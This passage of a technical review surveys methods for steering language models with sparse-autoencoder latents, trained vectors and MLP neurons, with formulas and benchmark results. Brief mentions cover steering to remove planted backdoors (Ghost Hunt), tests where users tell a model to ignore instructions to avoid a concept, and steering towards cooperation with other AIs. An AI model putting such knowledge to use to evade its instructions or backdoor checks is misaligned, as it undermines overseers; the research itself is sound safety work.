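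The frequency threshold produced most of the gain in safety but also much of the loss in mathematics. Without it, GSM8K accuracy on the base model was 68.92 percent instead of 65.05. These effects may arise partly because the thresholds made the edit stronger rather than cleaner. Wang and colleagues rescaled the vectors from Steering Target Atoms and contrastive activation addition to the same length to make the comparison fair. But when a filter removes part of a vector and the rest is stretched to the old length, the push along each remaining latent gets larger. In the worked example, if $\mathbf{d}_A$ and $\mathbf{d}_B$ are perpendicular, the unfiltered vector has length $\sqrt{2^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.6$. Dropping B and restoring that length raises the push along A from 2.0 to 3.6. Comparing the methods at coefficients that give equal safety would show whether the thresholds made the edit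 cleaner or only stronger.

The vector may also combine many latents. Wang and colleagues set each threshold at the value of the latent 35 percent of the way down the ranking. If the ranking covers a whole dictionary of 16,384 latents, about 5,700 pass each threshold. Fewer pass both, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many. A weighted sum of hundreds or thousands of latents can be a good steering vector, but it is not an atomic unit of knowledge in any ordinary sense.

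Two gaps in the tests make isolation harder to judge. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often the steered models refused harmless requests, which was one of the main side effects of steering refusal in 2024. They also tested only one trait outside safety, myopic reward, which means preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Contrastive activation addition, the version without thresholds and Steering Target Atoms all scored 74 on this trait, compared with 48 without steering, so choosing latents made no difference to the score. They acknowledge that the method is less effective for personality and do not know why.

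### Other rules for comparing activations

Several other methods use the same kind of data but keep different latents. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the strictest rule in *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, keeping a latent only if it is active on some positive examples and no negative ones. They strengthen those latents and set to zero any that show the reverse pattern, which also removes what the negative examples contain. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, this raised refusals of harmful requests from 94 to 100 percent. Contrastive activation addition reached 99 percent, a difference of two prompts out of 200. Text steered with this method had 0.95 grammatical errors per hundred tokens, compared with 1.18 for contrastive activation addition and 0.78 without steering. The rule depends heavily on the sample, because a single activation on a positive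 example can qualify a latent and a single stray one on a negative example excludes it.

In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead use the SAE as a filter. They keep the latents with the largest absolute differences, rebuild the activations from those latents, and compute an ordinary difference vector from the result. They also add back the reconstruction error, so the vector retains what the SAE failed to capture. In Llama 3.1 8B they kept between 1,000 and 10,000 latents. At the best of four settings, the success rate rose from 38 to 46 percent for cooperation with other AIs (a change of four prompts out of 50) and fell from 34 to 32 percent for refusal (one prompt out of 50).

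A ranking by activity can be full of latents that are active on almost everything. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, Xie (2025) found that the same two programming-related latents in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B were among the most active whether or not the prompt contained a formatting instruction. Xie therefore removed any latent that also ranked highly without the instruction. For prompts that asked for JSON, a structured data format, this left three latents with JSON-related labels. Steering with the best of them produced valid JSON 43.9 percent of the time, and steering with the worst never did. The plain difference vector succeeded 97.56 percent of the time. For lowercase text, single latents did nearly as well (91 and 92 percent) as the difference vector (96 percent), even though their labels had no obvious connection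 to lowercase.

*LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) uses random tokens to remove such latents. To find latents for Portuguese, it lists those active in each of 100 Portuguese sentences and deletes any also active in each of 100 sequences of random tokens. This removes nearly all of them, usually leaving fewer than five per language in Llama 3.1 8B, and the strongest one was enough to steer well. Without the random-token step, the combined score for using the right language and translating accurately was about 19 times lower.

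These latents come closer to isolation than the safety vectors do. When Wong and colleagues removed the directions of the top two latents for a language from the residual stream, the model became worse at predicting text in that language and hardly changed in the others. Removing the English directions had almost no effect, possibly because the model's general concepts are mixed up with English. Steering with LangFIR gave an average translation score of 21.8, slightly better than the 20.5 from a difference vector but well below the 30.8 from naming the language in the prompt. When the model had to read an English passage and answer questions about it in another language, steering scored 19.4 and prompting scored 10.8.

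Language is also unusually easy to isolate this way because it affects nearly every token, and random tokens provide easily generated examples of text without it. Contrasting examples for safety are harder to produce.

### Why the top-ranked latents are not the best set

All of these rules score latents one at a time. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) tested whether taking the latents with the highest scores gives the best combination, varying the number of latents from 100 to 1,500 across four rules and three tasks. As the number increased, success usually rose quickly and then levelled off or fell, which suggests that lower-ranked latents often contribute nothing or reduce success.

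They then fixed the number of latents at 100, kept the top 50, and drew the other 50 at random from those ranked 51st to 150th. Some of the 32 random sets steered better than the original top 100. With so many draws, a few would probably do better by luck, but the result shows that the exact ranking matters little.

Feature splitting offers an explanation. Some of the latents that share a split concept may be active often enough to score highly while others are not, even though they push the model in similar directions. Liu and colleagues therefore add neighbours. To choose $k$ latents, they start with the $2k$ highest-ranked and work down the list. They take each latent as a core latent, together with the latents from the same pool that point in the most similar directions, until they have $k$ in total. A neighbour $i$ gets less weight the less it resembles the set of core latents $C$:

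$$\bar z_i' = \bar z_i \cdot \max_{j \in C} \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)$$

The table gives success rates for making text more positive and less toxic, before and after adding neighbours. One of the rules, SpARE, ranks latents by mutual information, which measures how much we can learn about the model's behaviour from a latent's activity.

| Selection rule | Llama 2 7B: sentiment | Llama 2 7B: toxicity | Gemma 2 2B: sentiment | Gemma 2 2B: toxicity |
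|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in strength | 59.7 → 62.7 | 80.8 → 85.3 | 46.9 → 47.5 | 73.8 → 73.8 |
| Difference in frequency | 47.4 → 48.7 | 73.1 → 74.6 | 47.6 → 48.4 | 72.9 → 73.3 |
| Both (Steering Target Atoms) | 45.1 → 47.3 | 72.3 → 74.5 | 50.0 → 50.5 | 73.7 → 74.4 |
| Mutual information (SpARE) | 65.6 → 66.9 | 76.6 → 77.8 | 44.4 → 46.4 | 71.3 → 75.5 |

Adding neighbours helped in all 24 comparisons on these two models, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points. The comparisons included a third task, which tested whether a model relies on its prompt or its memory. The largest gain, 4.5 points, came from the strength rule on toxicity in Llama, where using more latents made the model produce meaningless text that counted as non-toxic. Gains on the larger Gemma 3 12B were also mostly small.

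The choice of rule often matters more than the neighbours do, and no rule is best in every case. SpARE scored far higher than Steering Target Atoms for sentiment in Llama but lower in Gemma. In Llama, Steering Target Atoms was no better for sentiment than contrastive activation addition, which scored 45.0.

The neighbours are not always relevant to the task. For toxicity, one highly ranked latent had a label about differing values in relationships, and its closest neighbours had labels about women's health at work and programming errors, with cosines of 0.54 and 0.44. The neighbours that clearly suited the task, with labels about profanity and anger, had cosines of only about 0.2 with their core latents. Liu and colleagues measured success and fluency but no other side effects, so we don't know whether the added latents make an edit less selective.

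Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, chooses the latents and their weights together. The method describes each dataset by how often every latent is active in it. If latent $j$ is active with probability $p$ in one dataset and $q$ in the other, the difference between them is

$$D_j = H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(q) ,$$

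where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. This is the average information, in bits, that the latent's being on or off gives about which dataset a text came from. It rates latents differently from a simple subtraction. A latent active in 25 percent of one dataset and none of the other scores 0.14 bits, while one active in 62.5 and 37.5 percent scores only 0.05, although the difference in frequency is 0.25 in both cases.

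The method then builds a vector that should bring the model's activation frequencies as close as possible to those of the target dataset. It adds one latent at a time, choosing the one that helps most given those already chosen, and recalculates all the weights. A near-duplicate of a chosen latent adds little, so it is unlikely to be selected. The method also rejects any latent that would shift the frequencies too far from those of general text, and it is the only rule here that explicitly limits side effects.

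Morise prompted Llama 3.1 8B to write a question about a topic and steered it towards one of seven kinds, such as questions about causes or alternatives. For four of the seven, over 90 percent of the questions were of the intended kind, and the method beat the filter of Zhao and colleagues on six. Stronger steering eventually damaged fluency, sooner for some kinds of question than for others. The method predicts how a push will change the latents' activity by decoding the push and encoding it again with the same SAE, which leaves out what later layers do with the push.

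### Why activity does not determine effect

That omission points to a problem with every rule based on comparing activations. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 2 9B. The model assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that a statistical method ranked first for this task barely changed that probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. The researchers picked this example after seeing the results, but they also prove a general point.

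Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and $y$ is zero in every example. One model outputs $x$ and another outputs $x + 100y$. The two behave identically on all the data, so no score computed from the examples can distinguish them, but pushing along $y$ changes nothing in the first model and has a huge effect in the second. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, each group of comparable prompts contained at most eleven examples, and a typical steering edit lay almost entirely outside the directions in which those examples varied.

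The kind of gradient estimate that Marks and colleagues used for subject–verb agreement supplies the missing information. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, it correctly predicted whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the output in 91 to 97 percent of cases where ablation had an effect. A linear probe was right in only 17 to 35 percent. Part of that gap may arise because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a latent that is never active there. Latents chosen by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than those chosen by correlation or similar tests.

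The gradient method needs a known answer whose probability it can measure, so it does not transfer directly to qualities such as safety in free text. Comparing contrasting examples may still find useful latents, but the proof shows that the comparison cannot guarantee the latents' effect, so someone has to measure that effect.

### Labelling latents from tagged posts

Jørgensen and Hansen found that latents chosen by their activity can steer well if the match between latent and concept is close enough. They used posts from eleven forums on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. For each latent, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and predicted that the post had a given tag if the share exceeded a threshold $\tau$. They scored each pairing of latent and tag with a calibrated F1 score:

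$$F = \max_{\tau}\ \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + w\,\text{FP} + \text{FN}}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

TP counts correct predictions of the tag, FP counts false alarms and FN counts misses. The share of posts with the tag is $\pi$. The weight $w$ adjusts the score to what it would be if that share were $\pi_0$, which makes rare and common tags comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, so for a tag on 5 percent of posts, a false alarm counts as much as 53 misses. They suggest that this works because people often mention topics they do not tag. A heavy penalty for false alarms favours high thresholds, which pick out posts mainly about the topic.

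They then discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairs from each forum. They tested these pairs on AxBench with the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, choosing the steering strength separately for each latent. For several forums, the average score was about the same as LoRA's but below prompting's. Leaving out the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement did not depend on measuring the latents' effects in advance. The same approach did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

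Their examples show that flawed answers can score well on AxBench. With a latent for alcohol turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French but added a warning about drinking too much, and the answer scored 1.5 out of 2. With a latent for ornithology turned up, it described Walt Disney as a bird that grew up among finches in Argentina. That answer scored 0 overall, but only because the judge failed to detect the birds. It still got partial credit for following the instruction, because AxBench does not check facts. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage".

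In their comparison with LoRA, Jørgensen and Hansen started with all the tags and all the latents and kept the pairs that matched best, whereas Wang and colleagues fixed the concept first and had to use whatever latents the SAE had for it. Concepts without a good latent therefore dropped out of Jørgensen and Hansen's average, as they do with output-score filtering. The tags may also have been easier concepts, since prompting scored higher with them than with AxBench's original labels.

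The result is good evidence that some latents steer well towards the concepts they represent, but it does not show how often someone who names a concept in advance will find such a latent. To test that, researchers would need to choose the concepts before looking at the SAE and count each concept without a usable latent as a failure.

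## Building a steering vector from its measured effects

A researcher can first measure what many vectors do and then build one with the effect they want, rather than picking latents and then checking what they do. Chalnev and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 as SAE-Targeted Steering. It runs the SAE on the text that a steered model writes. The steering vector doesn't have to be any latent's decoder direction.

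### Measuring what a vector makes the model write

The measurement has three steps:

1. Add a vector $\mathbf{v}$ at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and let the model continue a short opening such as "Last night".
2. Feed the finished text back into the model as far as layer 12, and encode the activations with an SAE of 16,384 latents.
3. Average each latent's strength over all tokens, and subtract its average on text written without steering.

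The result is one number per latent:

$$y_j(\mathbf{v}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}[z_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered}}[z_j]$$

A positive $y_j$ means the steered text contains more of whatever latent $j$ detects. The effect of steering often differs from what the vector's label suggests. One latent is active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", and steering with it made the model write the digits of years. Another is active on "say", and steering with it raised the activation of a latent for "hello".

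Some effects are hard to interpret. The month latent's largest effect, more than three times the size of the next largest, was on a latent that has no clear meaning and is active on 45 percent of tokens.

### Solving for the vector

Chalnev and colleagues then fitted a linear map from vectors to effects. Their data came from 50,000 vectors, all decoder directions from a larger SAE for the same layer. The map predicts

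$$\hat{y}_j = \mathbf{a}_j \cdot \mathbf{v} + b_j ,$$

where $\mathbf{a}_j$ is a learned list of weights for latent $j$ and $b_j$ is an offset that does not depend on the vector. If the rows of a matrix $\mathbf{A}$ are the $\mathbf{a}_j$, the vector that targets latent $j$ is

$$\mathbf{s} = \frac{\mathbf{a}_j}{\|\mathbf{a}_j\|} - \lambda\,\frac{\mathbf{A}^{\top}\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{A}^{\top}\mathbf{b}\|} ,$$

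with $\lambda = 1$, rescaled to length 1. Of all vectors of length 1, the first term has the largest predicted effect on latent $j$. The second term counteracts $\mathbf{b}$, the change that the map predicts whatever the vector.

Apart from that correction, the formula does not limit the vector's effects on other latents. One way to limit them is to use the pseudoinverse of the map to find the vector whose predicted effects come closest to raising latent $j$ and changing nothing else. Vectors found this way worked badly, averaging 0.120 on the nine-topic test, slightly worse than plain latents. An exact solution is generally impossible because a vector in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers and the map predicts 16,384 effects. The closest solution probably also relies on small predicted effects that are poorly estimated from the data.

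The simpler formula seems to limit side effects indirectly, because of how the researchers collected the data. They applied each vector at the strength that raised the model's prediction loss by 0.5, but recorded every vector as having length 1. Suppose two vectors raise the London latent equally per unit of strength, but one also disturbs many other things. The disruptive vector might reach the loss limit at a strength of 20 and the other at 60. The less disruptive vector would then have three times the recorded effect on the London latent, so the map would give more weight to its direction.

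On Gemma 2 2B, SAE-Targeted Steering had the highest average score, 0.360, and was the best method on seven of the nine topics. For London it scored 0.538, while contrastive activation addition and plain latents both scored below 0.05. Its lead was smaller on Gemma 2 9B, where it averaged 0.338, compared with 0.253 for contrastive activation addition and 0.218 for plain latents. Contrastive activation addition beat it on four topics there and roughly tied with it on a fifth.

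Part of the gain may come from how the judge, GPT-4o-mini, rates coherence. Most steering lowers coherence, but this method raised it at first, from 0.64 to about 0.71. The correction term alone did the same, but it also filled the text with proper nouns, and the judge may have rated such text as more coherent.

The scores are also weak evidence of isolation, because the judge checked only for the topic and coherent text. At strengths above 160, the London vector made the model write almost entirely about London's fashion shows and art exhibitions. Even at the best strength, 100, one of the four published samples was about the fashion scene in New York.

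### Targeting several latents at once

SAE-Targeted Steering needs a person to choose the target latent, and there may be no single latent for the concept. Feature Guided Activation Additions, the method of Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, gets its target from contrasting examples instead. Like Steering Target Atoms, it compares each latent's average strength on desired and undesired text. It then discards latents that are active on more than 1 percent of tokens, and those that respond most strongly to the marker at the start of a text. Finally, it keeps a few of the largest increases and decreases. If $\mathbf{t}$ is the resulting list of target changes, the steering vector is

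$$\mathbf{s} = \frac{\mathbf{A}^{\top}\mathbf{t}}{\|\mathbf{A}^{\top}\mathbf{t}\|} - \frac{\mathbf{A}^{\top}\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{A}^{\top}\mathbf{b}\|} .$$

With a single latent in $\mathbf{t}$, this is the earlier formula. Soo and colleagues reused the published maps for both Gemma models and reran the nine-topic test:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE latent | 0.140 | 0.227 |
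| Contrastive activation addition | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| SAE-Targeted Steering | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| Feature Guided Activation Additions | 0.470 | 0.398 |

The new method was best on eight topics in the smaller model but only four in the larger one. The researchers chose how many increases and decreases to keep by trying different numbers. The other methods have no such setting, so some of the improvement may come from this tuning.

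They also measured how much steering reduced the 2B model's general ability, testing vectors for three of the topics on 285 MMLU questions and a smaller set from the harder MMLU-Pro. Accuracy stayed near normal at strengths below 50, fell sharply between 50 and 150, and then approached zero. All four methods followed this pattern, so building the vector from measured effects did not noticeably widen the range of safe strengths.

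The London vector had its best topic score at a strength of 100, in the same model and at the same layer. If it behaves like the three vectors that Soo and colleagues tested, that strength seriously damages the model's general ability. Even the range that appears safe may be too wide, because multiple-choice tests can miss damage to written answers. Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) found this in *Ghost Hunt*, when they tried to switch off planted backdoors in 16 models by steering.

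### What a linear map misses

The map cannot be right at every strength, because a steering vector of zero has no effect, but the map predicts $\mathbf{b}$ for it. The largest entries of $\mathbf{b}$ are close to 1 in size, more than the 0.8 by which the "say" vector raised the "hello" latent. The true relationship must therefore be nonlinear somewhere between no steering and the strengths in the data.

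The relationship between a steering vector and its effects must also be nonlinear when the vector is reversed. Apart from the offset, a linear map predicts that reversing a vector reverses its effects. But a latent that is almost never active in ordinary text has an average strength near zero and cannot fall much further. The map was also fitted only to decoder directions added with a positive sign, so it poorly predicts the effects of suppressing a concept.

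Each vector contributed data at only one strength, and the map has no input for strength, so it could not have predicted that the London vector would turn to fashion at strength 160, or that Hewitt's single direction would have four different effects. Feature Guided Activation Additions also assumes that the effects of several targets add up, but Hewitt's other experiment shows that they don't always.

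The measured effects are also averages over many continuations, so they hide differences between contexts. If a vector made a model mention London in travel writing and football in sports reports, the map would show a moderate effect on both, but not the context in which each occurs. Chalnev and colleagues got similar results when they changed the opening of their test from "I think" to "Surprisingly,". But a base model tends to continue both openings with loose prose, and latents can have quite different effects in different contexts.

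The map cannot capture any side effect that the SAE has no latent for. On Gemma 2 9B, the SAE had no latent for London alone, so the researchers targeted a mixture of latents for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. The mixture worked fairly well (0.314), but the SAE could not have distinguished an unwanted increase in mentions of London from an increase in mentions of other cities.

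A variant that needs less compute has a similar weakness. *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space* (Makwana, 2026) inverted a published linear map that translates the activations of Qwen3-1.7B into words the model is likely to say, so that a few words could be turned into a steering vector. The vectors worked well for simple behaviours such as writing in capitals, but were brittle for complex behaviours that a few words cannot capture.

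A partial remedy is to vary the strength of the push. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains a method to estimate a separate coefficient for each token position by imitating the effect of a prompt. The method consistently beat constant coefficients and came close to or exceeded prompting. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (2026) reached a similar result by analysing an edit that GPT-6 Astra had made to a small Qwen model's weights to improve its mathematics. The edit amounted to a push along a fixed direction, with a strength that depended on the current activation. Training the part that sets the strength improved the edit further. Neither approach would help when a direction has different kinds of effect in different contexts.

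### Gradient search over sparse query features

*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026) computes a new edit for each response and applies it to the model's attention queries. A token's query is a list of numbers that determines which earlier tokens that token draws information from. Changing a query redirects attention without adding anything directly to the residual stream.

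They train a small SAE on the queries of each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) at a middle layer. For each class of behaviour $k$, they average the latents over examples to get a prototype $\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$. Given the latents $\mathbf{z}$ of the model's first answer, they define a score for the target class $T$,

$$P_T = \frac{e^{-\|\mathbf{z} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_T\|^2}}{\sum_k e^{-\|\mathbf{z} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_k\|^2}} ,$$

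and change $\mathbf{z}$ in small steps that increase $\log P_T$. They then decode the result and put it back into the model.

This looks like a search over individual latents, but it is much more restricted. Working out the gradient gives

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{z}} \log P_T = 2\Bigl(\boldsymbol{\mu}_T - \sum_k P_k\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_k\Bigr) .$$

Every step is therefore a mixture of fixed differences between prototypes, and only the proportions depend on the current activation. The search stays in one plane when there are three classes and moves along one fixed direction when there are two, in which case the activation affects only how far it moves.

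The main test asked models to write a path through a small grid that was as short, as safe (away from walls) or as long as possible. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on the task. These are the percentages for Qwen3-4B:

| Method | Short: success | Safe: success | Long: success | Short: invalid | Safe: invalid | Long: invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 53.9 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 38.8 | 39.6 | 19.9 |
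| Fixed vector, sparse queries | 54.8 | 14.2 | 8.2 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 24.4 |
| Gradient search, raw queries | 54.0 | 14.8 | 7.8 | 26.7 | 23.5 | 24.7 |
| Gradient search, sparse queries | 55.5 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 21.0 | 20.1 | 21.6 |

Most of the improvement on safe paths came from editing queries instead of the residual stream. Gradient search added one point to the fixed vector's score, and using an SAE added 0.4 points to gradient search, or about 12 of roughly 3,050 test examples. The SAE did reduce invalid paths by three to six points. In Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, however, contrastive activation addition produced fewer invalid paths than any of the query methods. (Two of its three figures for Llama are identical to those for Qwen, so one set may be a mistake.)

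In a second test, the researchers steered Phi-3 Mini's feedback on programming exercises towards one of six levels of thinking, such as remembering, evaluating or creating. GPT-4o judged the feedback to be at the intended level 25.4 percent of the time with the sparse search and 22.2 percent with contrastive activation addition, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing. When the researchers also penalised large changes to the latents, almost all the feedback came out as evaluation, the model's default, and attempts to steer towards creation succeeded only 3.3 percent of the time.

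Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas measured side effects by how far steering shifts the model's next-token probabilities. On TruthfulQA, gradient search raised Qwen's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 67.5 to 74.1 percent. The best fixed vector reached 70.8 percent and shifted the probabilities about 13 times as much. But this version of gradient search searched the raw queries and used no SAE, so the result supports adjusting each edit to the activation but doesn't test sparse features. A small shift on the steered questions is also weaker evidence of limited side effects than a good score on an exam in other subjects.

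### Training the vector directly

A researcher can also skip the SAE and train the steering vector itself to produce the desired text. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, do this with 72 instructions per concept, each paired with an answer $r_c$ that includes the concept and an answer $r_0$ that does not. With the vector added, training increases

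$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta}{|r_c|}\log p_{\mathbf{v}}(r_c) - \frac{1}{|r_0|}\log p_{\mathbf{v}}(r_0) ,$$

where $p_{\mathbf{v}}$ is the steered model's probability for an answer and $|r|$ is the answer's length in tokens. The weight $\beta$ is larger when the unsteered model considers the concept answer unlikely, as it would for a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

A second term trains the opposite edit, which removes the activation's component along the vector if that component is positive. This term rewards the model for preferring the ordinary answer. The same vector therefore has to both add and remove the concept. The researchers call this objective RePS, for reference-free preference steering.

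The table compares it with other methods on AxBench, where the maximum is 2.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| Vector trained to predict the concept answer | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 |
| Vector trained with BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
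| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

In January 2025, Wu and colleagues concluded from AxBench that steering was far behind prompting. Four months later, a trained vector beat prompting in one of these four settings and closed much of the gap in another. Prompting still scored clearly higher on Gemma 3 27B (1.547 to 1.269). But when users told that model to ignore instructions to avoid a concept, the vector suppressed the concept more reliably than the system prompt did (0.734 to 0.275).

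Hewitt goes further and writes that vectors trained by gradient descent also avoid "crosstalk-like effects", citing this work, a companion piece called *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*, and the 2024 paper that introduced BiPO. The last citation calls for caution, because BiPO trains a vector by gradient descent but scored below the difference of means in three of the table's four settings. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that BiPO fails at drastic changes because it keeps the model close to its original behaviour. So the training objective seems to matter at least as much as gradient descent.

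AxBench does not look for effects on other concepts, so it would miss most crosstalk. Success also does not show that the vector matches a unit of knowledge in the model, because training rewards any vector that makes the right answers more likely.

Someone who only wants to control a model may not care what the vector represents, but they still need to know what else it changes. A trained vector doesn't come with a list of related concepts to check. The measuring step of SAE-Targeted Steering could produce that list, because it works on any vector and shows which latents become more or less active in the steered text.

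## Neurons and text descriptions as alternatives to learned latents

Chalnev and colleagues could describe a steering vector's effects only in terms of the latents their SAE had learned. The neurons in a language model's MLP layers are another set of units, and they need no extra training and do not depend on an SAE's random seed. Most researchers had stopped trying to interpret neurons one at a time. In late 2026 several argued for trying again, and others questioned how much the new evidence shows.

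### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

In many current open models, including Llama and Qwen, a neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the rescaled stream vector that enters the MLP layer, the activation of neuron $j$ is a single number,

$$a_j = \text{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}_j \cdot \mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}_j \cdot \mathbf{x}), \qquad \text{SiLU}(s) = \frac{s}{1 + e^{-s}} ,$$

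and the layer adds $\sum_j a_j \mathbf{w}_j$ to the stream. The function SiLU is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to $s$ for strongly positive ones, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor decides the sign. Each neuron therefore has two poles, one that adds a multiple of $\mathbf{w}_j$ and one that adds a multiple of $-\mathbf{w}_j$.

The sum has the same form as an SAE's decoder, with $\mathbf{w}_j$ in place of a latent's decoder direction. But the sum equals the layer's output exactly, so ablating a neuron involves no reconstruction error. It also covers less than an SAE trained on the residual stream, which describes everything in the stream at that point, including what attention layers added.

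### Why researchers left neurons for SAEs

Early researchers assumed that some neurons respond to a single concept and developed ways to find and label them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), follow-up studies found that individual neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A famous example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

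Neurons in language models looked even less interpretable. Cammarata recalls two results from 2023 in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a one-layer language model on a 14-point rubric, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

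Superposition offered an explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. A network could pack these features into shared neurons in many almost equally good ways, so knowing which features share a neuron would reveal very little. Researchers turned to SAEs to separate the features. But *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can be polysemantic for other reasons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores only two features, along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, even though the layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

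*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives two further reasons for the move away from neurons. Representations seemed to change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Some computations, such as recalling a fact, also seemed to involve many neurons at once.

### Cammarata's case for going back

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped assemble the original evidence for superposition and thinks the field misread it. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with a similar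 structure.

On this account, the problem in InceptionV1 was mostly its architecture. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Earlier work had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer, but after retraining, between 99 and 100 percent of them were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had several for specific cars.

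For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which suggest that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the estimate rough and says it depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what one considers "one thing". For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines.

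Cammarata thinks much of what still looks polysemantic comes from recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This may well be how such neurons develop, but it makes the 90 percent figure hard to test, because a rater who counts any chain of associations as one function will find very few neurons with two.

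Arora, Wu and colleagues returned to neurons before Cammarata did. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), they found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs for tracing how a model reaches an answer. They used gradients to estimate which neurons mattered.

### Tests on a Qwen model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studies the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer has many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The paper tests for three ways neurons could fail as units: they might have no identifiable role on their own, respond to too many different things for a short description, or be hard to describe precisely enough for the description to predict them.

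They first ablated the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations on every forward pass, leaving the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with a target of 20 to 640 active latents per token. Neurons and SAE latents don't decompose the same thing, but neuron activations are clearly not too dense to work with.

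The researchers then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. This doesn't show that the passages that activate a neuron look alike, because a neuron might respond to a strange mixture of texts and still serve the same function in all of them.

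AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is an easy test, because even a vague description such as "geography" would rule out most random text. In simulation, a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and filled in activations predicted from its description. For strong activations, this undid 73 percent of the damage that such a repair could undo. They could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

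The method works best when a neuron's activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, where neurons had most of their influence and the descriptions were more precise. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### Larger models use more neurons per token

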